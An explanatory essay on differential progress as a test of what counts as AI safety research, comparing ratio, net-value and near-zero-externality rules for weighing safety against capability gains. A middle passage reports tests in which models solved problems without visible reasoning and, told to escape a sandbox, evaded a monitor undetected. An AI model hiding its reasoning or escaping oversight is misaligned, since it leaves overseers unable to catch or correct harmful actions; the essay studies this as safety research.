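# Differential progress as a test of whether research counts as AI safety work

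## Where the idea of differential progress comes from

In AI safety, differential progress means progress in making AI systems safe relative to progress in their general capabilities, which are broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning, prediction and accuracy on typical tasks. Some analysts of existential risk from AI use it as a test of what counts as safety research. Roughly speaking, they require a project to leave systems safer for their level of ability than they would otherwise have been, so a higher safety score isn't enough by itself.

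Suppose a team finds a new way to train a chatbot that makes it give fewer dangerous answers on a standard safety test, but also makes it noticeably better at mathematics and coding. A foundation with money for safety work has to decide whether this counts as safety research before it pays for a follow-up, and a laboratory has to decide before it hires the researchers onto its safety team. The laboratory also has to choose whether to publish the method, because publishing it would give competitors the gains in both ability and safety. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute observed that funders increasingly rely on judgements of this kind, and he worried that a poor definition would lead them to cause more trouble than they prevent.

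### Terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. One of his examples is a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, whose makers have given it the wrong goal. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

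In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) say that alignment research aims to develop techniques to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm, and that each of these techniques may well fail under some conditions. Many researchers use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting a system to pursue the goals that people intended it to have.

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Using more training compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, has generally produced more capable models. After pretraining, the model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering a question or refusing a dangerous one. In later training on human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts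 the model towards the kind they preferred. This technique made ChatGPT safer, but as the 2024 overview *AI safety strategies landscape* records, researchers still argue about its overall effect, partly because it may create an illusion of alignment that makes a deceptive model harder to spot.

Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks cover mathematics or coding, while others are proxies for safety, for instance by measuring the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

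### Absolute and relative progress

Two imaginary projects start from the same model, which refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and gets 60 of 100 questions right on a general test. Both raise refusals to 80. Project A leaves the general score at 60, while Project B raises it to 75. In absolute terms the two have done equally well, with ten more refusals each.

Now suppose that models are improving anyway, and that next year's model, with no safety research at all, would have refused 80 requests and scored 75 on the general test. Project B has then delivered next year's model a year early. A model of that ability is exactly as safe as it was always going to be, and everyone has a year less to prepare for it. Project A has made a model with this year's abilities as safe as next year's would have been. Only Project A has made relative progress. (The example assumes that refusals rise by themselves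 as models get more capable. Whether real safety scores behave like that is something researchers have to measure.)

### Bostrom's principle

The principle behind this comparison predates chatbots, and Bostrom based it on the limits of bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, governments probably can't stop people from developing it, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Governments and others can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. So he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate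 the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In the same short passage, Bostrom wrote that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral from a security point of view. He made an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", whose technological lead he counted as an advantage. A laboratory that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could make the same argument for its own capability research.

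He then named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. He reasoned that people will have to face its dangers at some point whatever they do, and that having it early would help with other threats, above all nanotechnology. Nielsen points out that, by this argument, work on superintelligence is itself differential technological development, which he suspects few people today would accept. He wonders how far the label just follows whichever danger is getting attention, since in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true. That seems a fair worry, because whether a technology counts as protective depends on which danger the person judging it has in mind.

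Bostrom returned to the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he answered the objection that steering technology is futile. He entertained a strong form of determinism, the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He replied that even then, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding can change all of these. He also noticed that scientists raise the futility objection when a government proposes to cut their funding but almost never when it proposes to increase it, although the argument would apply equally to both. The introductory post *Differential technological development* collects the main passages.

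Lecture notes by Owen Cotton-Barratt, *Differential progress and information hazards*, use a simple model to explain why the order of advances might matter more than the overall pace. In the first version, progress is a single number, and the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on that number and tails off once progress has gone far enough. The best policy is then to go as fast as possible, because every year spent in the dangerous stretch adds to the total risk. In the second version, progress has two dimensions, such as technology and coordination between countries. Each combination has its own level of risk, so the total depends on the route as well as the speed. Cotton-Barratt thinks the route plausibly matters more and is also easier to influence, though he lists the second claim among his open questions.

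The AI case fits this model, with safety and capability as the two dimensions. Project B speeds up AI development along its existing path, while Project A changes the path. The idea depends on safety not simply rising in step with capability. If it did, there would be only one path, and the case for speed would return.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom *Differential technological development* also quotes, argues that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century far better to live in, but that in the very long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. The post allows that faster growth might still have large long-term benefits, and might even reduce existential risk.

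### The policy version

For its first two decades, the idea circulated mostly among people already worried about existential risk. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted it for research funders, regulators and companies. Their model was climate policy, where governments had advanced low-emission technologies faster than the market would have, to limit harm from other technologies. They suggested doing the same for risks from synthetic biology and AI, by delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it.

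*Differential Technology Development*, a companion chapter by co-author Anders Sandberg, illustrates the three kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Examples are carbon capture at power stations and the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing its source. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. Sandberg also imagines technologies arriving in a different order. He writes that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if vaccines had come first.

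The approach only works if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, but their claims became more modest with each revision. The first abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By December 2023 the abstract offered one way to generate policy options, which governments should then examine more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, which Sandbrink (2024) published as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renamed the idea. Sandberg says the approach works badly when a technology's effects are indirect, and for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad. Although AI is among the most general-purpose technologies, he considers alignment a very clear case for the approach, because powerful AI that arrived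 before any method of making it safe would probably be disastrous.

### From whole technologies to single projects

Bostrom and Sandbrink's group compare whole technologies, such as vaccines and biological weapons. Other writers compare bodies of knowledge. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a passage that the research group Convergence Analysis quoted in a 2020 explainer, argued that a good outcome from advanced AI may depend on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, and nobody would ordinarily call such solutions technologies. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety outpaces work on AI capability. The essayist Brian Tomasik went further and tentatively suggested speeding up the social sciences relative to technology as a whole. (The explainer keeps the phrase "differential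 progress" for something broader again, which takes in political changes such as the spread of democracy. Outside AI safety the phrase often has this wider sense.)

The test for safety research applies the same idea on a much smaller scale, to a single research project. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued for it in 2022, and the textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* builds on it to advise individual researchers to watch the capabilities externalities of their work, meaning any side effect that increases general capabilities, and to aim to accelerate safety differentially.

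Differential progress can be harder to apply to a single paper than to a whole technology. A government can fund vaccines and restrict work on biological weapons, but anyone who funds a paper that improves both safety and capability gets both. Cotton-Barratt briefly mentions the "complication" that some technologies both reduce and increase risk. This is probably common in alignment, because alignment methods are safety technologies in Sandberg's sense and work by modifying the risky system. For example, a change that makes a chatbot better at doing what its user meant will often make it more useful as well.

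Bostrom's remark about neutral developments therefore matters far more here than it did in 2002. He could leave "equally" vague because people don't need to measure vaccines and anthrax on a common scale to know which to fund. A reviewer judging a single paper needs a way to weigh its safety gain against its capability gain, and the original principle doesn't provide one.

The effects of a piece of research can also be very hard to foresee, even for people whose job is to judge them. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no reason to stop its open publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

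When there are many funders, only one has to recognise that a project reduces risk for the work to go ahead, which Sandberg counts in favour of the whole approach. But one funder is also enough to start a project that looks like safety work but advances capability more than safety. If ten funders judge such a project independently and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 65%. Sandberg's remedy for such errors is for funders to coordinate, or at least to pool what they know before anyone acts.

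## The argument for judging safety research by relative gains

To make such judgements possible for single papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that researchers show that their work improves the safety-capabilities balance, which means how safe systems are compared with how capable they are. Laid out in steps, their argument goes like this:

1. Greater general capabilities can raise or lower the risk from AI.
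2. Work that raises a safety metric, a number meant to stand for some safety property, often raises general capabilities too.
3. So a higher safety metric doesn't show that total risk has fallen.
4. Other people will advance capabilities anyway, and capabilities research isn't neglected.
5. So safety research should make systems safer than they would have become by default.

The first three steps are about what a good result proves, and the last two are about what researchers should work on. A reader can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

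### Capability can help or harm

Hendrycks and Mazeika give several examples of capability making systems safer. Pretraining makes models more accurate and also more robust to attacks and unusual inputs. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause unforeseen side effects. One that plans further ahead might act more prudently and avoid steps it can't undo.

The same agent would also be better at doing damage, either on its own or for someone malicious. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to people, who can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. In 2022 they could cite experiments linking pretraining to robustness, but they could only point to losing control of a strong AI as a possibility.

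There is better evidence for the harmful side now, and it comes from monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought. Developers can have a second AI system read this text, check the model's actions, or do both, and block anything harmful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, call an agent monitorable to the extent that others can catch it when it does something undesirable. They had been testing frontier models before release, and in December 2026 they reported that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. This was after AISI had already warned of erosion in May, in a report based on 25 expert interviews that it introduced in *Will it become harder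 to oversee AI systems?*

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test, the researchers measured how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing anything down, since a monitor can't read unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

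The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If you count them, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. So it was often unwilling to do something it had become much better at, which fits the comparison with human character rather well. The test also has limits as a guide to ordinary use. AISI instructed the models to escape and tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

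OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes a fairly direct link between greater general ability and harder monitoring. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Later training by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for successful results, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Predicting text is about as general as a capability gets, so this is close to a pure case of capability making oversight worse.

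It would therefore be hard to defend the view that capability progress is simply good for safety, or simply bad for it.

### What a higher safety score proves

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the next two steps with a figure of three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to raise its score on a safety metric. Model B has a higher safety score than model A and the same general capabilities, while model C exceeds model A on both. (Model B corresponds to Project A in the earlier example about refusals, and model C to Project B.) Model C's overall effect is less clear than model B's because extra capability can help or harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't claim that this capabilities externality makes model C more dangerous than model A.

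Their examples of safety work that turns out like model C include training on users' preferences, since users prefer smarter models. But the premise is only that this happens "often", and they also describe safety work that makes models less capable. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) suggests that a model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still pose more total risk. It describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates the overall risk from the model's autonomous actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than its predecessors, and people were using it with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s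 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's analogy for this: a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide might put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because a good guide can take them up much harder mountains.

Anthropic estimates the risk in two parts, the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. Suppose an old model makes 200 harmful attempts in a million tasks and 10% of them succeed, which is 20 successes. A better-aligned successor makes only 100 attempts, but it is more skilled and 30% succeed, which is 30 successes. The harm has gone up by half even though the model makes half as many attempts. If customers also give the new model more tasks, the harm goes up further.

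This is good support for the third premise, but Anthropic itself made both of the judgements being compared. The company was also comparing whole models, so the case doesn't show that any particular safety project added to the risk. Most of the added capability may have come from people who weren't trying to improve safety.

### Measuring progress against the default

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety metric and how it affects metrics that correlate with general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. Researchers can then compare the two results to see whether the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

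Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the argument with anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a system normally receives, so that the system can alert a person or fall back on a cautious policy. Researchers commonly score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Among ordinary image classifiers the two scores are correlated, so a team can get a better anomaly detector just by building a better classifier. The plot also includes a method that improves detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

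As an example of how to read such a plot, suppose ordinary classifiers with 70% accuracy have an AUROC of 75%, and every two points of accuracy add one point of AUROC. One team builds a classifier with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 80%. It has gained five points on the safety metric, but the trend line already gives 80% for a classifier that accurate. Another team keeps the classifier with 70% accuracy, finds a better way to detect anomalies, and also reaches an AUROC of 80%. The trend line gives 75% at that accuracy, so this team is five points above it.

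A third team might raise accuracy to 74% and AUROC to 80%. The default AUROC at that accuracy is 77%, so the team is three points ahead of it, but it has also made the classifier more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika give two recommendations that conflict in this case. The milder one is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which the team has arguably done (the score depends on whether one uses a ratio or some other formula). The stricter one is to avoid capabilities externalities, which the team has failed to do. Their reason for the stricter recommendation is that safety research should improve safety by more than the default, but this supports only the milder one. There is still a practical case for the stricter one, because researchers have an interest in overrating the safety benefits of their own work, and a rule against raising capabilities leaves them less room to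 do so.

In this example, the default gets safer as models get more capable. For monitoring, AISI's and OpenAI's findings suggest that the default is getting worse. If so, a project that kept monitorability at today's level would make no absolute progress but would still be a relative gain. Judging research by relative gains can therefore be more generous than using a plain safety score, as well as stricter.

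Some researchers are trying to improve monitorability, not just preserve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it. The training also helped monitors predict safety-relevant behaviour on three benchmarks when applied to models that had not lost monitorability. It is designed to preserve useful capabilities, which would make the result a present-day example of model B. It is also designed to avoid making models better at choosing what their written reasoning reveals, since that would undo the benefit.

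### The questionnaire for authors

An experiment on one model shows only a method's immediate effects. To cover later effects as well, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the "x-risk sheet", a 15-item questionnaire that authors can fill in for their papers. The first eight items are about long-term impact, and six more are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and must then describe a way it could hasten capabilities or bring existential risks closer.

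The other four items on the balance are checkboxes. Authors tick the first if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study, and the second if it helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency or planning. They tick the third if the work concerns a skill that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in people, and the fourth if it advances safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities. A tick is some evidence against the work, but it isn't conclusive.

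Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, and these show more of the difficulties than the blank form does. For an influential paper on adversarial training, they left all four boxes empty because the method lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive. But they ticked an earlier box for methods that trade off strongly against capability or economic value, and they note that drawbacks of this kind are why most real-world image classifiers don't use adversarial training. A method can therefore do very well on the balance between safety and capabilities by making models worse, but hardly anyone will adopt it.

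They also mention that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They call this a one-off with limited potential for further gains, which may be right. But it is still a capabilities externality, and the two-step test would have missed it because accuracy fell in the original experiments.

Another sheet covers a paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues on whether agents behave morally in 25 text adventure games. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. The team acknowledges on the sheet that this contributes to general capabilities research, but leaves the box for helping with efficiency unchecked because other tools already offered similar speed-ups. That's a reasonable judgement about a small matter, but the team was assessing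 its own work, and a laboratory with a much larger externality could give the same reason. The sheets seem more useful for getting researchers to think about side effects than for giving funders a verdict they can rely on.

### Should a careful team race ahead?

Few people dispute that capabilities research has plenty of money and talent. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that one more researcher therefore adds less there, as with any problem that many people already work on. They think safety has plenty of neglected problems that researchers can make progress on now, without waiting for stronger models or building them. A separate literature discusses an objection to this view.

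Someone might accept all this and still want to advance capabilities, because it matters who builds strong AI first. If strong AI is coming anyway, a team with good motives might do more for safety by building it before careless competitors do. The team could then use its lead to test its systems properly and to slow down when that matters most.

Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they say, racing wouldn't necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety. Recent evidence on cyber capabilities gives some support to their doubt about keeping a large lead. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This evidence covers only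 one field. It also measures how far open models trail closed ones, and a leader's closest commercial rivals could be less far behind.

A few months might be enough for some useful safety work, so the evidence doesn't defeat the objection. But the lead helps only if the team stops to use it, and a team that has raced for years to stay in front will be under pressure to keep going. Every team can also believe it has the best motives. If three laboratories all speed up for this reason, they may end up in the same order as before, with less time for everyone. Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to race, though it doesn't show that racing is always a mistake.

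Another objection applies even to model B. If safety research makes systems look safe, companies may deploy them sooner. The essay *When is AI safety research harmful* describes a world without any basic safety work, where household robots kill babies while cleaning. Nobody could make money from such robots, so the industry might never build something much more dangerous. The essay still says that safety research very likely reduces existential risk if powerful AI does get deployed. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies in 2022 clearly lacked credible safety efforts, so a false sense of security was more a danger for the future. This leaves a gap in their argument, because a project can improve the balance and still increase total risk if it leads to enough extra deployment.

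### How much does acceleration matter?

To get from "mixed" to "avoid", the argument also needs an assumption that the five steps don't state. It must assume either that faster progress is harmful on balance, or that the possible harm is so much worse than the possible benefit that it deserves extra weight. If extra capability were instead as likely to help as to harm, and by similar amounts, its expected effect would be about zero. Model C would then be a riskier bet than model B but no worse on average, and researchers would have little reason to avoid capabilities externalities. Someone who worries about extinction will probably believe both versions of the assumption, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon and thinks the risk is small may believe neither.

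The size of the side effect matters too, and the fourth premise can also be used to argue that it is small. If thousands of people are advancing capabilities anyway, a safety team that happens to find a useful technique has probably found it only a little before someone else would have. Paul Christiano made this argument about training on human feedback, saying that the incidental capabilities progress from safety research is usually a small part of total progress. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that the downsides are much higher than they appear and that a merely plausible argument isn't a good enough reason to push capabilities forward.

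Suppose safety researchers are 5% of the field, and each advances capabilities a fifth as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher. Together they speed up progress by about 1%. If dangerous AI would otherwise be ten years away, it arrives roughly five weeks sooner. Whether the safety research justifies the lost time depends on what it achieved and on how much those five weeks of preparation were worth. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't estimate either.

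## Three ways to compare a safety gain with a capability gain

To weigh what a project achieves against the time it costs, a funder needs some kind of formula. The two recommendations from Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a ratio and a ban on capabilities externalities, while Paul Christiano prefers to subtract the harm done by extra capability from the safety gain. Write S for the safety that a project adds and C for the general capability that it adds. The three rules are then:

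- Ratio: fund the project with the highest S ÷ C.
- Net value: fund the project with the highest S − X × C. X is the exchange rate, meaning how much safety progress is needed to make up for one unit of capability acceleration.
- Near-zero externalities: consider only projects whose C is close to zero, and fund the one with the highest S.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects, P, Q and R, which all take the same amount of labour. The numbers for P and Q come from Christiano's early 2023 comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. R has a larger side effect.

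| Project | S | C | S ÷ C | Net value if X = 0.2 | Net value if X = 2 | Net value if X = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.8 | 8 | −2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 12 | 6 | 2 | 10.8 | 0 | −60 |

A funder who uses the ratio picks Q. The ratio is undefined when C is zero, but it grows without limit as C approaches zero, so Q ranks first. A funder who uses the near-zero rule also picks Q, since it's the only project with no side effect.

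With net value, the answer depends on X. R beats P if 12 − 6X is more than 10 − X, or when X is below 0.4. P beats Q if 10 − X is more than 1, or when X is below 9. So the funder should pick R if X is below 0.4, P if X is between 0.4 and 9, and Q if X is above 9.

Christiano argued that P is plainly better than Q because it achieves ten times as much safety with a small side effect. The ratio doesn't measure how large the gains are. By ratio, a project that added a hundredth of a unit of safety and no capability would also beat P, which can't be right unless capability is extraordinarily harmful.

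Ratios are useful, though, for choosing among options under a fixed limit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. This developer does best to adopt the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. By analogy, a funder might accept a limited amount of acceleration and try to get as much safety as possible in return.

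But labour is limited too. Suppose the funder has ten teams, each able to run one project like P, Q or R, and will accept 5 units of capability in total. If the funder ranks projects by ratio, all ten teams will run projects like Q, producing 10 units of safety in total and using none of the capability allowance. Five projects like P and five like Q would produce 55 units of safety and stay within the limit.

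### The averaging problem

"Improve the ratio" could also refer to the whole field's ratio, which makes the test much easier to pass. Suppose all research so far totals S = 2 and C = 10, a ratio of 0.20. A new project with S = 1 and C = 4 brings the totals to 3 and 14 and raises the ratio to 0.21, even though it adds four times as much capability as safety.

A student's average mark works the same way, rising whenever a new mark is above the old average. To raise the field's ratio, a project needs to add only more than 0.20 units of safety for each unit of capability. This threshold is lower when the field's record is worse. A larger project of the same kind scores even better, since adding S 10 and C 40 would raise the ratio to 0.24.

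Saying that a project adds "more capability than safety" means little without a common unit. But changing the units doesn't affect how the project's ratio of the two gains compares with the field's, because it multiplies both ratios by the same amount.

### What the exchange rate stands for

A simple model gives X a more concrete meaning. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once the field has made a fixed amount of capability progress, and the outcome depends on how much safety progress people have made by then. If a project adds one unit of capability, the field has one less unit to go before dangerous AI arrives. X is the amount of safety work everyone else would have done while the field made that unit of progress.

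In the averaging example, if the rest of the field produces 0.2 units of safety per unit of capability, the new project's net value is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so it's slightly worth doing after all. If the field now produces 0.5 units, the net value is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and the project does harm. The field's past totals matter only as a guide to its current rate.

It also matters which weeks the field loses. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying capable models, speeding up capabilities today removes weeks with weaker models, when research is less useful. But some preparation, such as training new researchers or passing laws, depends on calendar time. That work loses its final weeks, which may be the most valuable.

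Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, leans towards the more relaxed view. (RLHF is training on human feedback.) He expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people have systems much closer to posing a risk. He also argues that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk then.

X could even be negative, in which case extra capability would count in a project's favour. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* considers a world where some routes to superintelligence are safer than others. Someone who thinks language models are the safer route might speed them up so that they reach superintelligence first. With the essay's illustrative numbers, this lowers the chance of doom by almost three percentage points. The author warns readers not to take the numbers seriously, partly because so many people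 are already trying to advance language models that one more may make little difference.

### Choosing the units

Neither S nor C has a natural unit. Christiano suggested defining the units so that one unit of each takes similar labour to discover. This puts safety and capability on a common scale, but two discoveries that each take a month can differ enormously in how much good or harm they do.

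A different problem with using test scores is that the choice of scale can change which project looks better. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a reliability scale called "nines", in which each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has two. A system with success rate p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines.

Suppose one method raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 70% to 80%, and another raises it from 98% to 99%. In percentage points, the first gain is ten times as large. In nines, the second gain is larger, at about 0.30 compared with 0.18. Nines seem more suitable when a single failure could be catastrophic, and percentage points may be better when each failure does a similar, limited amount of damage.

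Time may be the most useful unit for measuring a capability gain. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind proposed asking how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. If S is measured as the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, X is how much that chance rises for each week of preparation lost. People will disagree about the value of X, but they will at least be estimating the same quantity.

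The proposal was a reply to the post's claim that small gains compound. The post argues that progress looks exponential for a while, so a little extra progress early on can bring catastrophe significantly closer. The researcher replied that under exponential growth, compounding doesn't change the time saved. If capability doubles every year, a 1% boost brings a milestone forward by about five days, whether it is three years away or thirty.

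Another commenter thought the post's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. In the standard version of such a curve, a 1% boost shortens the remaining time by about 1%. That's about 36 days if ten years remain and about a week if two years remain, so earlier boosts do take away more time. Progress might look like this if AI systems took over more and more of the research that improves them.

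### Subtracting the default

As with the anomaly detectors, S should include only safety beyond the default trajectory, so a funder has to subtract any safety that the project's extra capability would have brought anyway.

This can change the ranking. Suppose ordinary progress brings one unit of safety with each unit of capability. P's safety gain then falls from 10 to 9, Q's stays at 1, and R's falls from 12 to 6, because half of it would have come with ordinary capability progress anyway. R's net value becomes 6 − 6X and P's becomes 9 − X, so R can't rank above P unless X is negative.

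Altman said in the interview that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing", because progress on capabilities had also let OpenAI make its systems safer. Christiano replied that what matters is how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Even if a smart system will understand that it shouldn't kill people, people gain nothing by reaching that stage sooner, because the less capable systems before it weren't going to kill them anyway.

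He made an exception for accidents. A smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading a situation, so faster progress does reduce such accidents. He considered them mostly non-catastrophic and only a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research.

If another group would soon have found the same technique, a fair comparison discounts both the safety gain and the capability gain, because that group would have delivered both. Discounting only the capability gain gives the research too much credit for safety.

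### A standard of rightness and a rule for deciding

In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Christiano and Hendrycks also argued about whether safety researchers should avoid any work that improves capabilities. Christiano thought this would be a bad policy because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He thought the tradeoff wasn't "even close".

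Hendrycks replied that the underlying goal was a better safety-capabilities ratio, but that the rule to follow in practice was to minimise capabilities externalities. He was using a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes a choice right and the procedure people should use to choose. A utilitarian, for example, can believe that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness and still advise people to keep their promises without working out the consequences each time, because they would often miscalculate in their own favour.

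He favored the strict rule because the effects of research are uncertain, the rewards for making models more capable are huge, competitors add pressure, and people are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do is right. He also wanted a goal that a large field could measure. Researchers can test whether a method raises general capabilities, but it's much harder to check someone's belief that a capability gain now will reduce risk later. He acknowledged that he might just be particularly risk-averse.

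These reasons count to some extent against letting teams calculate their own net value, because a team can skew its estimates of S, C and X in its own favor. Suppose the team behind P reports an S of 10 and a C of 1, but the true figures are 3 and 4. With X at 1, the project appears to be worth 9 but is actually worth −1. A funder with a strict rule and an independent test of capability would have turned it down.

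Christiano rejected the ratio even as a standard, for the reason P and Q illustrate, and proposed net value instead. He also objected to the strict rule, comparing it to following a moral rule regardless of consequences when most of the good arguments for doing so don't apply. He wanted a quantitative discussion and said he hadn't seen reasonable rough calculations that supported so much emphasis on externalities.

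Much depends on how good the clean projects are. Hendrycks thought there were plenty, including work on transparency, anomaly detection, hidden backdoors in models and most kinds of adversarial robustness. If he's right, Q is an unfairly weak example. A clean project with an S of 8 would beat P whenever X is above 2. Christiano was less optimistic, partly because, unlike Hendrycks, he counted making a product more useful as a capabilities externality. A strict rule might also improve the available projects over time by giving researchers a reason to look for cleaner methods.

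Researchers' biases could distort their estimates in either direction. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* sets a high standard of proof because capabilities work attracts money and prestige. The commenter from DeepMind said that many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable contributing to a problem that could end humanity, that their friends may expect them to avoid capabilities work, and that some simply prefer mathematical puzzles to engineering. Such researchers may well overestimate C. Each description could be accurate for a different group, so a funder would need to know something about a team before guessing which way its estimates are biased.

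Teams can get around the strict rule too. "Near zero" needs a cut-off, and if the cut-off is 0.5 units per paper, the team behind R could split its work into 15 papers that add 0.4 units each. Every paper would pass, and together they'd add the same 6 units of capability.

A funder could also keep the net value formula but correct for bias, for example by halving every claimed safety gain and tripling every claimed capability gain. P's net value would then be 5 − 3X, Q's would be 0.5 and R's would be 6 − 18X. P would win if X were between about 0.07 and 1.5, compared with 0.4 and 9 before. This makes it much harder for a project with side effects to beat Q, but doesn't rule it out. However, somebody still has to choose X, and that person may also be biased.

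### How much do safety researchers speed up progress?

Christiano guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about capabilities externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would probably add only about 3%, because researchers crowd each other and progress depends heavily on compute. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so their effect should be smaller.

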